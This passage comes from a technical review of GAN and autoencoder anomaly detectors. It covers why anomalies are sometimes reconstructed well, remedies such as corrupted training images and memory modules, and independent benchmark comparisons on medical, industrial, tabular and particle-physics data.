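- The average of two such poor reconstructions forms an artificial anomaly, which the trained generator then reconstructs.

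The second phase takes only 75 training steps. The detector then scores an input x by D(G(x)), the discriminator's output for the reconstruction. On Ped2 this gave an AUROC of 0.981, 5.2 percentage points above the ordinary combination of generator and discriminator. The result stayed steady over many passes.

The second phase is not adversarial, because the generator no longer changes. The improvement therefore supports using a trained network to assess reconstructions, but not necessarily training two networks against each other. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) moves further from adversarial training by optimizing its two networks cooperatively. Their losses fall together and the AUROC on Ped2 stabilizes, whereas the losses of adversarially trained denoising autoencoders tend to fluctuate.

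Recent detectors based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also use trained networks to score anomalies. In *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026), replacing the discriminator's score with the size of the reconstruction error worsened detection of abnormal brain scans. *SurvAD* (2026) reports a narrower benefit in locating anomalous pixels. The reconstruction error alone had an average precision of 76.8%, and a learned comparison network alone had 69.4%. The network helped only when it was used just to raise the error at suspicious pixels, which gave 78.8%. Letting it lower the error as well reduced the result to 75.2%.

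### Ensembles of GANs

Han and colleagues expected several generators to cover more of the space around the normal data and so give each discriminator more varied practice anomalies. Their ensembles have three generators, each with its own encoder, and three discriminators. Each training step updates one generator and one discriminator, both picked at random. The anomaly score is the average over all nine pairs. Training takes about three times as long as it does for a single model.

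On MNIST and CIFAR-10, one class at a time was anomalous and the other nine were normal. The retinal test used scans of three conditions as anomalies: abnormal blood vessel growth, swelling caused by diabetes, and deposits called drusen. The table gives AUROCs for a single model and for the ensemble:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.790 → 0.857 | 0.611 → 0.685 | 0.666 → 0.800 |
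| EGBAD | 0.496 → 0.525 | 0.462 → 0.538 | 0.610 → 0.705 |
| GANomaly | 0.768 → 0.830 | 0.620 → 0.714 | 0.637 → 0.741 |
| Skip-GANomaly | not reported | 0.731 → 0.868 | 0.766 → 0.869 |

Two of the MNIST averages here differ from the published ones, which do not match the results for the individual digits. The paper gives 0.673 for the single GANomaly, but its ten results average 0.768, so the ensemble's gain is about 0.06, not the stated 0.23. The stated gain seems to be a relative one calculated from the wrong average, since (0.830 − 0.673)/0.673 is 0.23. For the single f-AnoGAN, the paper gives 0.799, but the ten results average 0.790.

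Several comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also uneven, because Han and colleagues copied the single-model results for EGBAD, GANomaly and Skip-GANomaly from earlier papers. EGBAD's original MNIST results were AUPRC values, so its apparent gain on MNIST is a comparison between two different measures. With birds as the anomaly, Skip-GANomaly's AUROC rose from 0.448 for the single model to 0.998 for the ensemble. Averaging is unlikely to turn a ranking worse than chance into an almost perfect one, so something else in the implementation probably changed. The same ensemble did worse than the published single model on cars, frogs and planes.

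The retinal comparison looks fairer, and all four ensembles did better there. In an appendix to the preprint, Han and colleagues (2020) report that each condition had 250 test images and that the combined test used all 750. If the same trained detector had been used throughout, its combined AUROC would equal the average for the three conditions. Instead, each test had its own training run, and the combined result fell below that average for all four single models and all four ensembles, by 0.04 to 0.12. Chance is unlikely to explain a lower result in all eight cases. One possible explanation is that the researchers chose the best settings or stopping point for each condition separately, which makes the combined results in the table safer to rely on.

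Han and colleagues varied the weight of the discriminator features in the score to find out where the gain comes from. Increasing this weight improved detection, more for ensembles than for single models. Plots of the features showed a similar difference. With a single discriminator, the features of new normal images differed from those of training images, a sign of overfitting, and were mixed with those of anomalies. With an ensemble, the averaged features of new normal images resembled those of training images, and anomalies lay further away.

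These results suggest that better discriminators help, but they do not separate this effect from the benefit of averaging. The paper does not test an ensemble of plain autoencoders, which would also smooth out errors. The largest reported gains are also well above the average. Going from one to three generators and discriminators raised the AUROC by an average of 35.9% with ships as the anomaly, but the relative gain over all ten CIFAR-10 classes was about 16%, and larger ensembles added little.

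### Training without the adversarial loss

The adversarial loss may also help by improving the reconstructions. Han and colleagues derive one way this could happen. If x̂ is the reconstruction of a training example xᵢ, and xᵢ gives the maximum in their theorem, then D*(xᵢ) − D*(x̂) = ‖xᵢ − x̂‖. Raising the discriminator's realness score for x̂ then moves x̂ closer to xᵢ, much as a reconstruction loss would. But if a different training example gives the maximum, the adversarial loss pulls x̂ towards that example instead.

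The most direct test is to retrain a detector without the adversarial loss, changing nothing else. *Hybrid Deep Network for Anomaly Detection* (2019) does this for a video detector that combines reconstruction and classification losses, and gives three results for each of four datasets. Adversarial training improved the results on Ped2 by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. The gain on Avenue and Belleview was at most one point. On Traffic-Train, it lowered all three results by 2.9 to 4.4 points. The paper suggests that camera shake changed the texture of the small image patches unpredictably, which made it hard for the discriminator to tell real patches from reconstructed ones. It advises against adversarial training when the camera is unstable.

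The discriminator helped more consistently in a test on faces. *Spoof Face Detection Via Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training* (2020) trains models on live faces to detect spoofs, such as a photograph held up to the camera. It trains on one dataset and tests on another, then swaps them. Without a discriminator, the autoencoder's error rates in the two tests were 25.6% and 47.3%. These rates average the share of spoofs missed and the share of live faces rejected, so guessing would give 50%. Adding the discriminator reduced the error in both tests.

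Adversarial training doesn't always need a separate discriminator. *adVAE* (2019) trains the encoder and generator of a variational autoencoder against each other, so that each learns to distinguish normal latent vectors or images from artificial abnormal ones. Removing either adversarial objective weakened detection. As in the second phase of *Old is Gold*, the networks train on examples designed to resemble anomalies, which an ordinary GAN produces only incidentally.

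On retinal scans, an adversarial autoencoder detected anomalies no better than a plain autoencoder but located them more accurately, according to *[Paper Review] f-AnoGAN* (2020), a reader's summary of the f-AnoGAN paper. The plain autoencoder was the worst at locating anomalies because it adapted too closely to the anomalous regions and reproduced them along with the healthy tissue.

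## Why are some anomalies reconstructed well?

An autoencoder that reproduces both healthy and diseased tissue violates the assumption behind all these detectors, that a model trained only on normal data will reproduce anomalies badly. Training does not enforce this assumption, because the reconstruction loss measures errors only on normal examples. Two models that reproduce those examples equally well have the same loss, even if one also reproduces every anomaly perfectly. In the extreme case, a network that copies any input has zero loss and detects no anomalies.

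Designers usually try to stop an autoencoder from copying its input by keeping the latent vector short. *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Bauer, Nakajima and Müller, 2022) points out that such limits do not penalise the model for reproducing anomalies.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Suppose every normal input consists of two equal numbers between 1 and 3, such as (2, 2). A linear autoencoder can encode an input as the average of its two numbers, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and decode it as (z, z). This reproduces every normal input exactly, but it also reproduces (1000, 1000) exactly. The input (2, 3) becomes (2.5, 2.5), a squared error of 0.5. A detector that scores inputs by reconstruction error therefore ranks (1000, 1000) as more normal than (2, 3).

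Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every optimally trained linear autoencoder has this flaw. If the normal data have an average of zero, the autoencoder reconstructs an input x, written as a row of numbers, as

x̂ = x V Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along which the normal data vary most, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Take any point a = cVᵀ on the plane that these vectors span. Its reconstruction is cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a, so the error is zero. Since c can be any size, a can be arbitrarily far from the normal data.

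Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving further out may no longer switch any unit on or off, and the network is then linear there. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off, largely avoid this problem. But when Bouman and Heskes trained a small sigmoid network on two clusters of points, it still reconstructed some points between the clusters well.

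Similar failures occur on MNIST. An autoencoder with two latent dimensions, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, reconstructed one artificial image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The artificial image shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the decoder generated the artificial image, which therefore contained only details the decoder can produce. Real handwriting has details that two latent dimensions cannot capture. A detector would still rank the artificial image as more normal than every training digit.

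Bouman and Heskes had to search the latent space for this image, so the result does not show how often natural anomalies go undetected. The failure depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Without anomalies to test on, an operator cannot tell whether a particular network is affected. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such images before relying on a detector.

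Using a GAN only partly prevents anomalies from being reconstructed well. In the two-number example, a generator G(z) = (z, z) trained with z between 1 and 3 produces only normal data for z in that range. But if an encoder or a search can return z = 1000, the detector reconstructs the anomaly (1000, 1000) perfectly. GANomaly has even less protection against this because its decoder never trains on random latent vectors.

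### Normal data in several groups

Autoencoders can also reconstruct anomalies that lie between groups of normal data. Suppose some normal inputs have the form (a, 0) and others the form (0, b). A linear autoencoder that reproduces both groups must also reproduce every sum (a, b), including (1, 1), which belongs to neither. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this *join blindness*, after the join, the smallest flat space that contains all the groups. Only a nonlinear network can reproduce the groups without the rest of the join, and the ordinary loss does not penalize it for reproducing the rest.

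A network with too little capacity can have the opposite problem, called *meet preference*. It keeps mainly the features that all groups share, so it reconstructs normal inputs badly and raises false alarms. Shortening the latent vector can therefore replace missed anomalies with false alarms.

Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, using nine latent numbers. The autoencoder reconstructed 8s badly, as intended, but reconstructed 1s well. They attribute its success with the 1s to join blindness. A second autoencoder, trained on the latent vectors of the first, detected the 1s, mostly by reconstructing them as 7s.

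### What went wrong in GANomaly and ALAD

GANomaly reproduced the digit 2 even though it had trained only on the other nine digits. Akcay and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of MNIST, which let the model learn enough to draw an unseen digit. In their CIFAR-10 and X-ray examples, the model failed to reproduce anomalies, as they had expected.

The paper also reports that the latent distance still separated the 2s from the normal digits. The detector can therefore still flag them, but this doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that the reconstruction lacks the anomaly and so its latent vector does too. If the reconstruction does contain a 2, the difference must come from something else. A likely source is the second encoder, which has never trained on a 2 and may encode it differently from the first.

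Similarity between normal and anomalous classes does not always prevent good detection, though Akcay and colleagues blamed it for their lower scores on CIFAR-10. Skip-GANomaly's AUROC was above 0.9 when cars were the anomaly and trucks were among the normal data, and vice versa.

ALAD fails differently. When the 3s in the house-number dataset SVHN were the normal data, it reconstructed other digits, such as 2s and 5s, relatively well but made them look like 3s. Likewise, when cars were the normal class, its reconstructions of trucks and ships looked like cars. The generator thus produced normal-looking images, as intended, but the closest ones were too similar to the anomalies to produce a large error. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* suggests that visual similarity is the cause.

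Some images may be easier to reconstruct than others, whatever they show. In *Spot The Odd One Out*, Dehghanian, Saravani and colleagues (2023) retrained ALAD and obtained an AUROC of 0.457 with cars as the normal class and 0.432 with trucks, both below chance. The anomalies therefore tended to score lower than the normal images. Similarity alone would not explain this, because it should make the two groups score about the same.

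Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and found that it reconstructed strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the squared error it had on sharp ones, probably because blurred photographs contain little fine detail. Its average AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133.

A detector can also miss a defect that it has correctly removed from the reconstruction. If a grey stain lies on grey metal, replacing it with clean metal changes the pixels very little, so the reconstruction error is small. Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020), in *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, observed this on low-contrast defects.

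### Skip connections and copying

A short latent vector often makes reconstructions blurry, which raises the error on normal images too. Skip connections like those in Skip-GANomaly restore the detail, but they also let the network copy defects. Two studies measured the effect on MVTec AD, the collection of product and material images. Collin and De Vleeschouwer worked with greyscale images, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Divide-and-Assemble*, with colour ones. The table gives average AUROCs for whole images:

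| Model | Collin and De Vleeschouwer | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.794 |
| With skip connections | 0.62 | 0.736 |
| With skip connections and stained training images | 0.89 | not tested |
| With a memory of single feature positions | not tested | 0.802 |
| With skip connections and a memory of larger blocks | not tested | 0.845 |
| The same, with adversarial training and discriminator features | not tested | 0.895 |

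Skip connections lowered the average in both studies, although they helped with some materials. For tiles, Hou and colleagues found an increase from 0.696 to 0.986, which they attribute to the uniform texture.

Copying remains a concern in recent work. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the perfect reconstruction of defects as a general problem of earlier methods. *GT-PSSM* (2026), which concerns time series, notes that fitting the training data more closely can worsen detection because the model may copy anomalies too. In its own model, however, fit and detection improved together.

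The MNIST network of Bouman and Heskes reconstructed some anomalies well even though it had only two latent dimensions, too few to copy an image, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. Preventing copying helps but does not guarantee that anomalies will be reconstructed badly.

### Corrupting the training images

One remedy is to damage normal images and train the network to restore the originals, so that copying the input no longer gives a low loss. Ferrari and colleagues used this remedy for their vial images. Collin and De Vleeschouwer added an irregular ellipse of a random grey shade to each training image, a corruption they call *stain noise*.

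The stains raised the AUROC of the network with skip connections from 0.62 to 0.89, but that of the plain autoencoder only from 0.74 to 0.75. They apparently removed the main drawback of skip connections while keeping their sharper reconstructions.

The type of damage mattered too. Random noise over the whole image gave averages of only 0.65 to 0.70, depending on its strength, and artificial scratches gave 0.77. Stains sometimes worked better than scratches even on defects that looked more like scratches. For screws, though, one level of random noise reached 0.99 and stains only 0.74, so the type of damage that works best on average can work poorly for a particular product.

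Bauer and colleagues blend new content into parts of each image while roughly preserving the colours, which makes the damage harder to recognise. They train the model with one loss term for keeping the intact regions and another for restoring the damaged ones. They prove that, as the number of pixels grows, the model approaches an orthogonal projection, which maps a partly damaged image to the nearest normal one. The reconstruction error then measures the distance to the normal data, which makes it suitable for detecting anomalies. However, the result concerns partial damage, and an object of the wrong class has no intact normal surroundings from which to restore it.

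### Limiting reconstructions with a memory

A *memory module* restricts what the decoder receives. It stores a set of typical normal features, compares each encoded feature q with the stored items m₁, …, m_N, and passes on a weighted average of them:

q̂ = Σ wᵢ mᵢ

The weights wᵢ are larger for items that resemble q. Hou and colleagues ignore items with weights below 1/N, since mixing many normal items could otherwise reproduce an anomaly. The decoder never receives q itself.

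An earlier design, MemAE, looks up each position of the encoded image separately. In Hou and colleagues' version, this raised the AUROC by only 0.008 over a plain autoencoder. They argue that such small pieces can be assembled into almost anything. For example, if the normal images have diagonal stripes, single light and dark squares can also form vertical stripes. Blocks large enough to contain part of a diagonal stripe would not fit the vertical pattern, but very large blocks would not fit new normal images either.

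Their experiments support this. Treating the encoded image as a single block gave an AUROC of 0.716. Dividing it into grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 blocks gave 0.784, 0.821 and 0.845, and a 16×16 grid gave 0.813. Finding the best grid size without examples of anomalies would be difficult, because it depends on how the defects differ from normal images.

In the same study, an adversarial loss alone raised the plain autoencoder from 0.794 to 0.812, but the block-memory model only from 0.845 to 0.847. Most of the block-memory model's further rise to 0.895 came from including discriminator features in the anomaly score.

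Bouman and Heskes note that adding memory to a network can severely reduce its ability to reproduce normal data and makes training more complicated.

### Training for poor reconstruction

Dehghanian and colleagues object that earlier detectors had no means of forcing a model to reproduce anomalies badly. Their detector, RCALAD, extends ALAD in two ways. It adds a discriminator that examines an image, its reconstruction and both latent vectors together, and it trains on additional inputs from a *supplementary distribution* σ(x), in practice random Gaussian noise. The extra term in the objective is

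E[log(1 − D_xz(x, E(x)))], averaged over x from σ

The discriminator D_xz learns to reject these pairs, while the encoder learns to make them pass as pairs from normal data. This training is meant to make the model reconstruct even a strange input as something normal-looking, so that the error is large. In one published example, the model reconstructs a dog as a car.

The theory behind this term is incomplete. The discriminator receives both the noise image and its latent vector, so it could reject the pair from the image alone. A perfect discriminator would then give the encoder no guidance on which latent vector to output.

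Adding only the noise inputs to ALAD raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.593 to 0.642, but lowered it on SVHN from 0.573 to 0.568. Adding the new discriminator as well raised the scores to 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.577 on SVHN. Forcing reconstructions to look normal can therefore help, but random noise may be too different from a wrong digit to help much on SVHN.

Yamaç and colleagues instead start from altered versions of normal examples. If x is a normal example, x̃ its altered version and x̂ the reconstruction of x̃, their *push-and-pull* loss is

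d(x̂, x) + max(0, α d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

where d is a distance and α sets the strength of the push. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original, and the second pushes it away from the altered input. Suppose x = 2, x̃ = 3 and α = 1. Copying the altered input gives x̂ = 3 and a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, while restoring the original gives a loss of zero. Without the second term, copying would cost only 1.

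On MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, this loss alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding the second autoencoder raised it to 0.909, and also penalising dense activations raised it to 0.928. On CIFAR-10, with one normal class at a time, the two-stage method averaged 0.717, compared with 0.593 for ALAD and 0.618 for AnoGAN. The ALAD and AnoGAN figures match those in the RCALAD paper and probably come from earlier work. The two-stage method also had an advantage because Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

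The effect was much larger on damaged photographs. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, a plain autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.504 and the push-and-pull version averaged 0.929. The new loss made the squared error on clean photographs about 90 times larger, but the error on strongly blurred ones rose far more. Training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes, yet the detector still reached 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater scenes. The method's proof covers only alterations like those used in training, so it does not guarantee such results on other kinds of anomaly.

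## How do these detectors rank in independent comparisons?

Comparisons of detectors are more reliable when run by people who did not invent the methods. Researchers who propose a detector usually choose its rivals, datasets and settings, and their detector nearly always comes first. Their paper can still provide a useful comparison between two older detectors. In these more reliable comparisons, GAN detectors now usually rank below methods that use features from a large pretrained network, although f-AnoGAN still does well on some medical images.

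### Defects in industrial products

AnoGAN did better than a plain autoencoder in an early test on images with defects, some with very little contrast. *Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning based Image Completion* (2018) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for AnoGAN, 0.78 for the autoencoder and 0.99 for the paper's own method. The areas under the precision-recall curve were only 0.08 for AnoGAN and 0.01 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.63 for the new method, so most of AnoGAN's alarms would have been false. The test was also easier for AnoGAN than factory inspection would be, because it left out patches of a kind that AnoGAN seemed unable to reconstruct and others where its search had apparently got stuck.

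PatchCore is a much stronger method than the original GANomaly for this kind of inspection. It clearly beat GANomaly on cut-off wheels and on MVTec AD in tests by Song and colleagues. They were promoting a third detector, derived from GANomaly, so they had no reason to favor PatchCore.

PatchCore does not reconstruct anything. It compares each patch of a new image with stored features of normal patches, which come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scores the image by the patch that fits worst. Leaving out a final adjustment, the score is

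A(x) = max over patches p of min over m in M of ‖φ_p(x) − m‖

where M is the memory of stored features and φ_p(x) stands for the features of patch p. Suppose each patch has two features and the memory holds (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the patches of a new image have the features (0.9, 0) and (1, 1), the first is 0.1 away from its nearest neighbour and the second is 1 away, so the image scores 1. A single odd patch is enough to raise the score, however large the rest of the image is.

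### Two medical benchmarks that disagree

Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BMAD*, compared 15 detectors on six sets of medical images. They started from each method's original settings, trained it five times, and kept the version that did best on a small validation set containing anomalies. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Dataset | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly | PatchCore | Best of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
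| Brain MRI (BraTS2021) | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.917 | 0.917 (PatchCore) |
| Liver CT | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.603 | 0.723 (SimpleNet) |
| Retinal OCT (RESC) | 0.774 | 0.526 | 0.916 | 0.916 (PatchCore) |
| Retinal OCT (OCT 2017) | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.986 | 0.986 (PatchCore) |
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.832 (CS-Flow) |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon16) | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.693 | 0.775 (MKD) |

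GANomaly came last or second to last on five of the six datasets. f-AnoGAN matched PatchCore on tissue slides but came last on chest X-rays. f-AnoGAN's result on OCT 2017 is especially disappointing because it was designed for retinal scans, and nine of the other detectors scored above 0.9 on that dataset.

f-AnoGAN looks better in *MedIAnomaly* (2024), which compares 30 methods on seven datasets and averages three training runs. Most of its reconstruction methods share the same small autoencoder, so that differences between them come mainly from how they are trained and scored. The last column below shows a version of this autoencoder that compares images through the features of a pretrained network instead of pixel by pixel.

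| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly | Autoencoder with pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.675 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.629 | 0.753 |
| Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.957 |
| Brain MRI (BraTS2021) | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.599 | 0.851 |
| Retinal photographs (LAG) | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.856 |
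| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 0.745 | 0.739 | 0.634 | 0.684 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon16) | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.502 | 0.761 |

f-AnoGAN beat the plain autoencoder on five of the seven datasets, with the largest gains on chest X-rays. Its networks have about 12 times as many parameters, but size alone probably does not explain the gain. Enlarging the autoencoder to 11.8 million parameters raised its AUROC on the RSNA X-rays only from 0.675 to 0.681. Shortening its latent vector from 16 numbers to 4 raised it to 0.729, still well below f-AnoGAN's 0.808. This is some of the better independent evidence that adversarial training or discriminator features can help. GANomaly's average over the seven datasets, however, was slightly below the plain autoencoder's.

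*BMAD* and *MedIAnomaly* report very different results for f-AnoGAN on images from the same source. On the RSNA X-rays, it scores 0.552 in *BMAD* and 0.808 in *MedIAnomaly*. On Camelyon16, it scores 0.695 in *BMAD* but 0.425, worse than guessing, in *MedIAnomaly*. The researchers selected and divided the images differently and trained the networks with different settings, and it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. A detector's ranking on a well-known dataset can therefore depend heavily on how researchers prepared the data.

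### Medical comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *BenchReAD*, a comparison on retinal images, Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that PatchCore was still the best detector trained only on normal images. They tested it against several newer methods, but not against a GAN. PatchCore came second overall to DRA, which also learns from labelled anomalies. DRA did worse than PatchCore on some diseases missing from its training data, such as macular holes, which is a good reason to train on normal data alone. Lian and colleagues also consider OCT 2017 too easy to be the only test, because the best scores on it are nearly perfect.

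Reconstruction methods related to diffusion models now lead at outlining brain lesions. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained detectors on almost 3,000 healthy people's scans and tested them on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and small white matter lesions. They measured accuracy with the *Dice score*, twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of the two areas. Disyre did best overall, followed by ANDi. PatchCore and other feature-based methods performed poorly on small lesions but handled scans from unfamiliar scanners better.

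Even the leading methods are not ready for clinical use. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 depending on the method and the lesion, and all the detectors raised more false alarms on brain scans of men and older people. Most methods had almost the same accuracy when trained on only 3% of the healthy scans, so collecting more normal data would probably not solve these problems.

Frotscher and colleagues did not report results for a GAN either. Leaving GANs out of a benchmark suggests that its organisers no longer count them among the leading methods, but it does not show that GANs would have performed worse. In *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography*, the baseline f-AnoGAN did worse on 1,200 scans from an outside source than on the original test scans, with one of its scores falling from 0.763 to 0.679.

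### Why pretrained features and diffusion models do better

*MedIAnomaly* comes close to isolating the effect of pretrained features. The autoencoders in the first and last columns of its table have the same design but measure the distance between an image and its reconstruction differently, both in training and in scoring. Measuring this distance with pretrained features raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.875 on the RSNA X-rays and from 0.368 to 0.761 on tissue slides, but lowered it on skin lesions. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi made a similar change to GANomaly for cargo inspection and got a smaller gain.

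The likely reason is that a network trained to recognise many kinds of objects has learned to respond to shapes and textures that never occur in the normal data. A GAN trained from scratch learns only from normal images and its own imitations of them, so it has no information about what a tumour looks like. Bao and colleagues give two further reasons why feature-based methods did better in their tests: a good generative model may also reproduce anomalies, and pixel differences may miss an abnormality in the structure of the image. PatchCore avoids the first problem because it has no decoder.

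Pretrained features don't beat f-AnoGAN everywhere, however. *MedIAnomaly* includes a detector that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of ResNet18, a network pretrained on ImageNet and not trained further on medical images. This detector did better than f-AnoGAN on the RSNA X-rays, the tissue slides and one of the two brain datasets, but worse on the other four datasets.

f-AnoGAN has to regenerate the whole image from a short latent vector. Diffusion models improve reconstruction by adding noise to the image itself and then removing it, which keeps much of the normal detail and, ideally, erases the anomaly. Too little noise leaves the anomaly in place, and too much changes normal tissue as well.

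A diffusion model's performance depends heavily on the type of noise it uses. In *MedIAnomaly*, a diffusion model with Gaussian noise scored 0.523 on the RSNA X-rays and did worse than f-AnoGAN on six of the seven datasets. Simplex noise, which forms smooth irregular patterns, raised its score on the X-rays to 0.794. AutoDDPM, a more elaborate diffusion method that replaces suspicious regions, scored 0.836 on the X-rays and 0.807 on tissue slides, where f-AnoGAN failed. But f-AnoGAN beat AutoDDPM on four datasets, so diffusion models have a less consistent advantage in detecting abnormal images than in locating the abnormal regions.

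### Tables of numbers

No method has a comparable lead on tabular data. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) ran 98,436 experiments with 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and found that none of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than the rest. This fits ALAD's near tie with Isolation Forest on the Arrhythmia dataset.

The best choice depended on the kind of anomaly. To test this, the researchers generated four kinds:

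- *Local anomalies* lie slightly outside their own neighbourhood of normal points.
- *Global anomalies* are scattered across the whole range of the data.
- *Clustered anomalies* form a group of their own away from the normal data.
- *Dependency anomalies* have ordinary values for each feature but in combinations that break the usual relationships between features.

On a given kind of anomaly, the best unsupervised algorithm could beat methods trained with labels. On the ordinary datasets, though, most methods that use a few labels beat the best unsupervised one when just 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labelled. Someone who already has a few known anomalies may therefore gain more from using them than from switching to another unsupervised detector.

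These results apply only indirectly to detectors trained on verified normal data, because the unsupervised algorithms in *ADBench* trained on unlabelled data that could include anomalies. The benchmark converts its image datasets into tables of features from a pretrained ResNet18, because earlier work had found that these features work better than raw pixels.

### ALAD in particle physics

Anomaly detectors can also be tested on particle physics data, without using pretrained image networks. Instruments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) record proton collisions, known as events, as lists of particles with their energies and directions. Events explained by known physics are the normal data, and events that involve an unknown particle are the anomalies. Physicists want to find these anomalies without first having to guess what the particle is.

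Knapp, Cerri and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection on CMS Open Data*, trained ALAD on 3.4 million simulated events, each described by 39 numbers. They compared it with a variational autoencoder on four hypothetical new particles. ALAD did clearly better on one, a particle that decays into four electrons or muons, and about equally well on the other three. Four of the researchers had also worked on the autoencoder, so they had little reason to make it look weak. But the team adjusted ALAD's architecture to do well on the same four particles, so its results are optimistic.

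Knapp and colleagues then applied ALAD to real collisions from 2012, treating the top quark as if it were undiscovered. They flagged about one event in a thousand. In simulated events with known labels, this selection raised the ratio of top-quark pairs to background about twentyfold. The flagged real events had unusually many jets (sprays of particles), often from bottom quarks, and selecting events with these properties gave an almost pure sample of top quarks. The researchers knew what they were looking for, but the experiment shows how physicists could use an anomaly score to find and then describe something new.

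ALAD faced more competition in the Dark Machines challenge. Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, compared 16 methods, in more than 1,000 variants, on over a billion simulated events. They judged the variants mainly by how much each one would improve the chance of a discovery. If S signal events stand out against B background events, the significance of the excess is about S/√B. A detector that keeps a fraction ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background multiplies this by

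SI = ε_S / √ε_B

Keeping 10% of the signal and 0.01% of the background gives 0.1/√0.0001 = 10, a tenfold improvement. A value below 1 means the detector makes a discovery harder.

For each variant, the researchers took the best improvement for each hypothetical signal and then the median over all signals. On the first dataset, the best variant of ALAD had a median of 2.85 and a simple autoencoder had 0.98. A *normalising flow*, a network built from invertible steps, had the highest median, 15. Unlike a GAN, it can calculate the probability density of any input. Two methods reached 10 by combining flows with networks trained to give every normal event the same output.

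ALAD did better by a stricter standard. Only one of the more than 1,000 variants, an ALAD model, kept at least some events of every signal when the threshold let through just 0.1% of the background. With so many variants, this could be luck.

The researchers then tested some of the variants on a second dataset with secret signals. Eight had a median improvement above 2 on both datasets. All eight used either a flow or an autoencoder trained only to give its latent vectors a fixed distribution. None was an ALAD model, which was good at finding particular signals but not new physics in general. The particle physics results therefore give little support to the idea that GANs are the best choice where no suitable pretrained network exists.

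### How published scores become too high

The ALAD entries in the Dark Machines comparison came from a scan of 96 models, and those that looked best on the first dataset did much worse on the secret one. Choosing a model by its test results can exaggerate its performance. If 96 equally good models have measured AUROCs that vary randomly by 0.02 around 0.70, the best of them will typically show about 0.75. Aarrestad and colleagues suspect over-optimisation for ALAD, but the winning flow also fell sharply, even though it did not come from a large scan. The new signals may therefore have been different enough to change the ranking even without over-optimisation.

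GANomaly's loss weights and latent size were chosen by AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies. In *MedIAnomaly*, the plain autoencoder's AUROC on one set of brain scans ranged from 0.366 with a latent size of 1 to 0.871 with a latent size of 32. The best size on the RSNA X-rays was 4, which gave only 0.708 on those brain scans. A researcher who has only normal data can't measure AUROC and has to guess the right size for each dataset.

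Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem. Zaheer and colleagues found that a detector's AUROC can change considerably from one pass through the data to the next, so reporting the best pass on the test data inflates the result. Bao and colleagues used separate validation images for this choice, which is better, but these images also included anomalies. OCT 2017 had only 32 validation images, too few to identify the best version reliably.

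Results from a single training run can mislead too. Over the five runs in *BMAD*, GANomaly's AUROC on OCT 2017 averaged 0.705 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One run could easily have scored 0.80 and another 0.60, and that difference is larger than the improvement many papers claim for a new method.

Many papers copy the scores of older methods instead of retraining them. *AFiRe* (2025), which proposes a method for X-rays, takes its rivals' results on children's chest X-rays from earlier papers, although it retrains all of them for another dataset. Copied scores can mislead. On the RSNA X-rays, if a paper prepared the data as *MedIAnomaly* did but copied f-AnoGAN's score from *BMAD*, a new method that performed only as well as f-AnoGAN would appear to beat it by 0.26.

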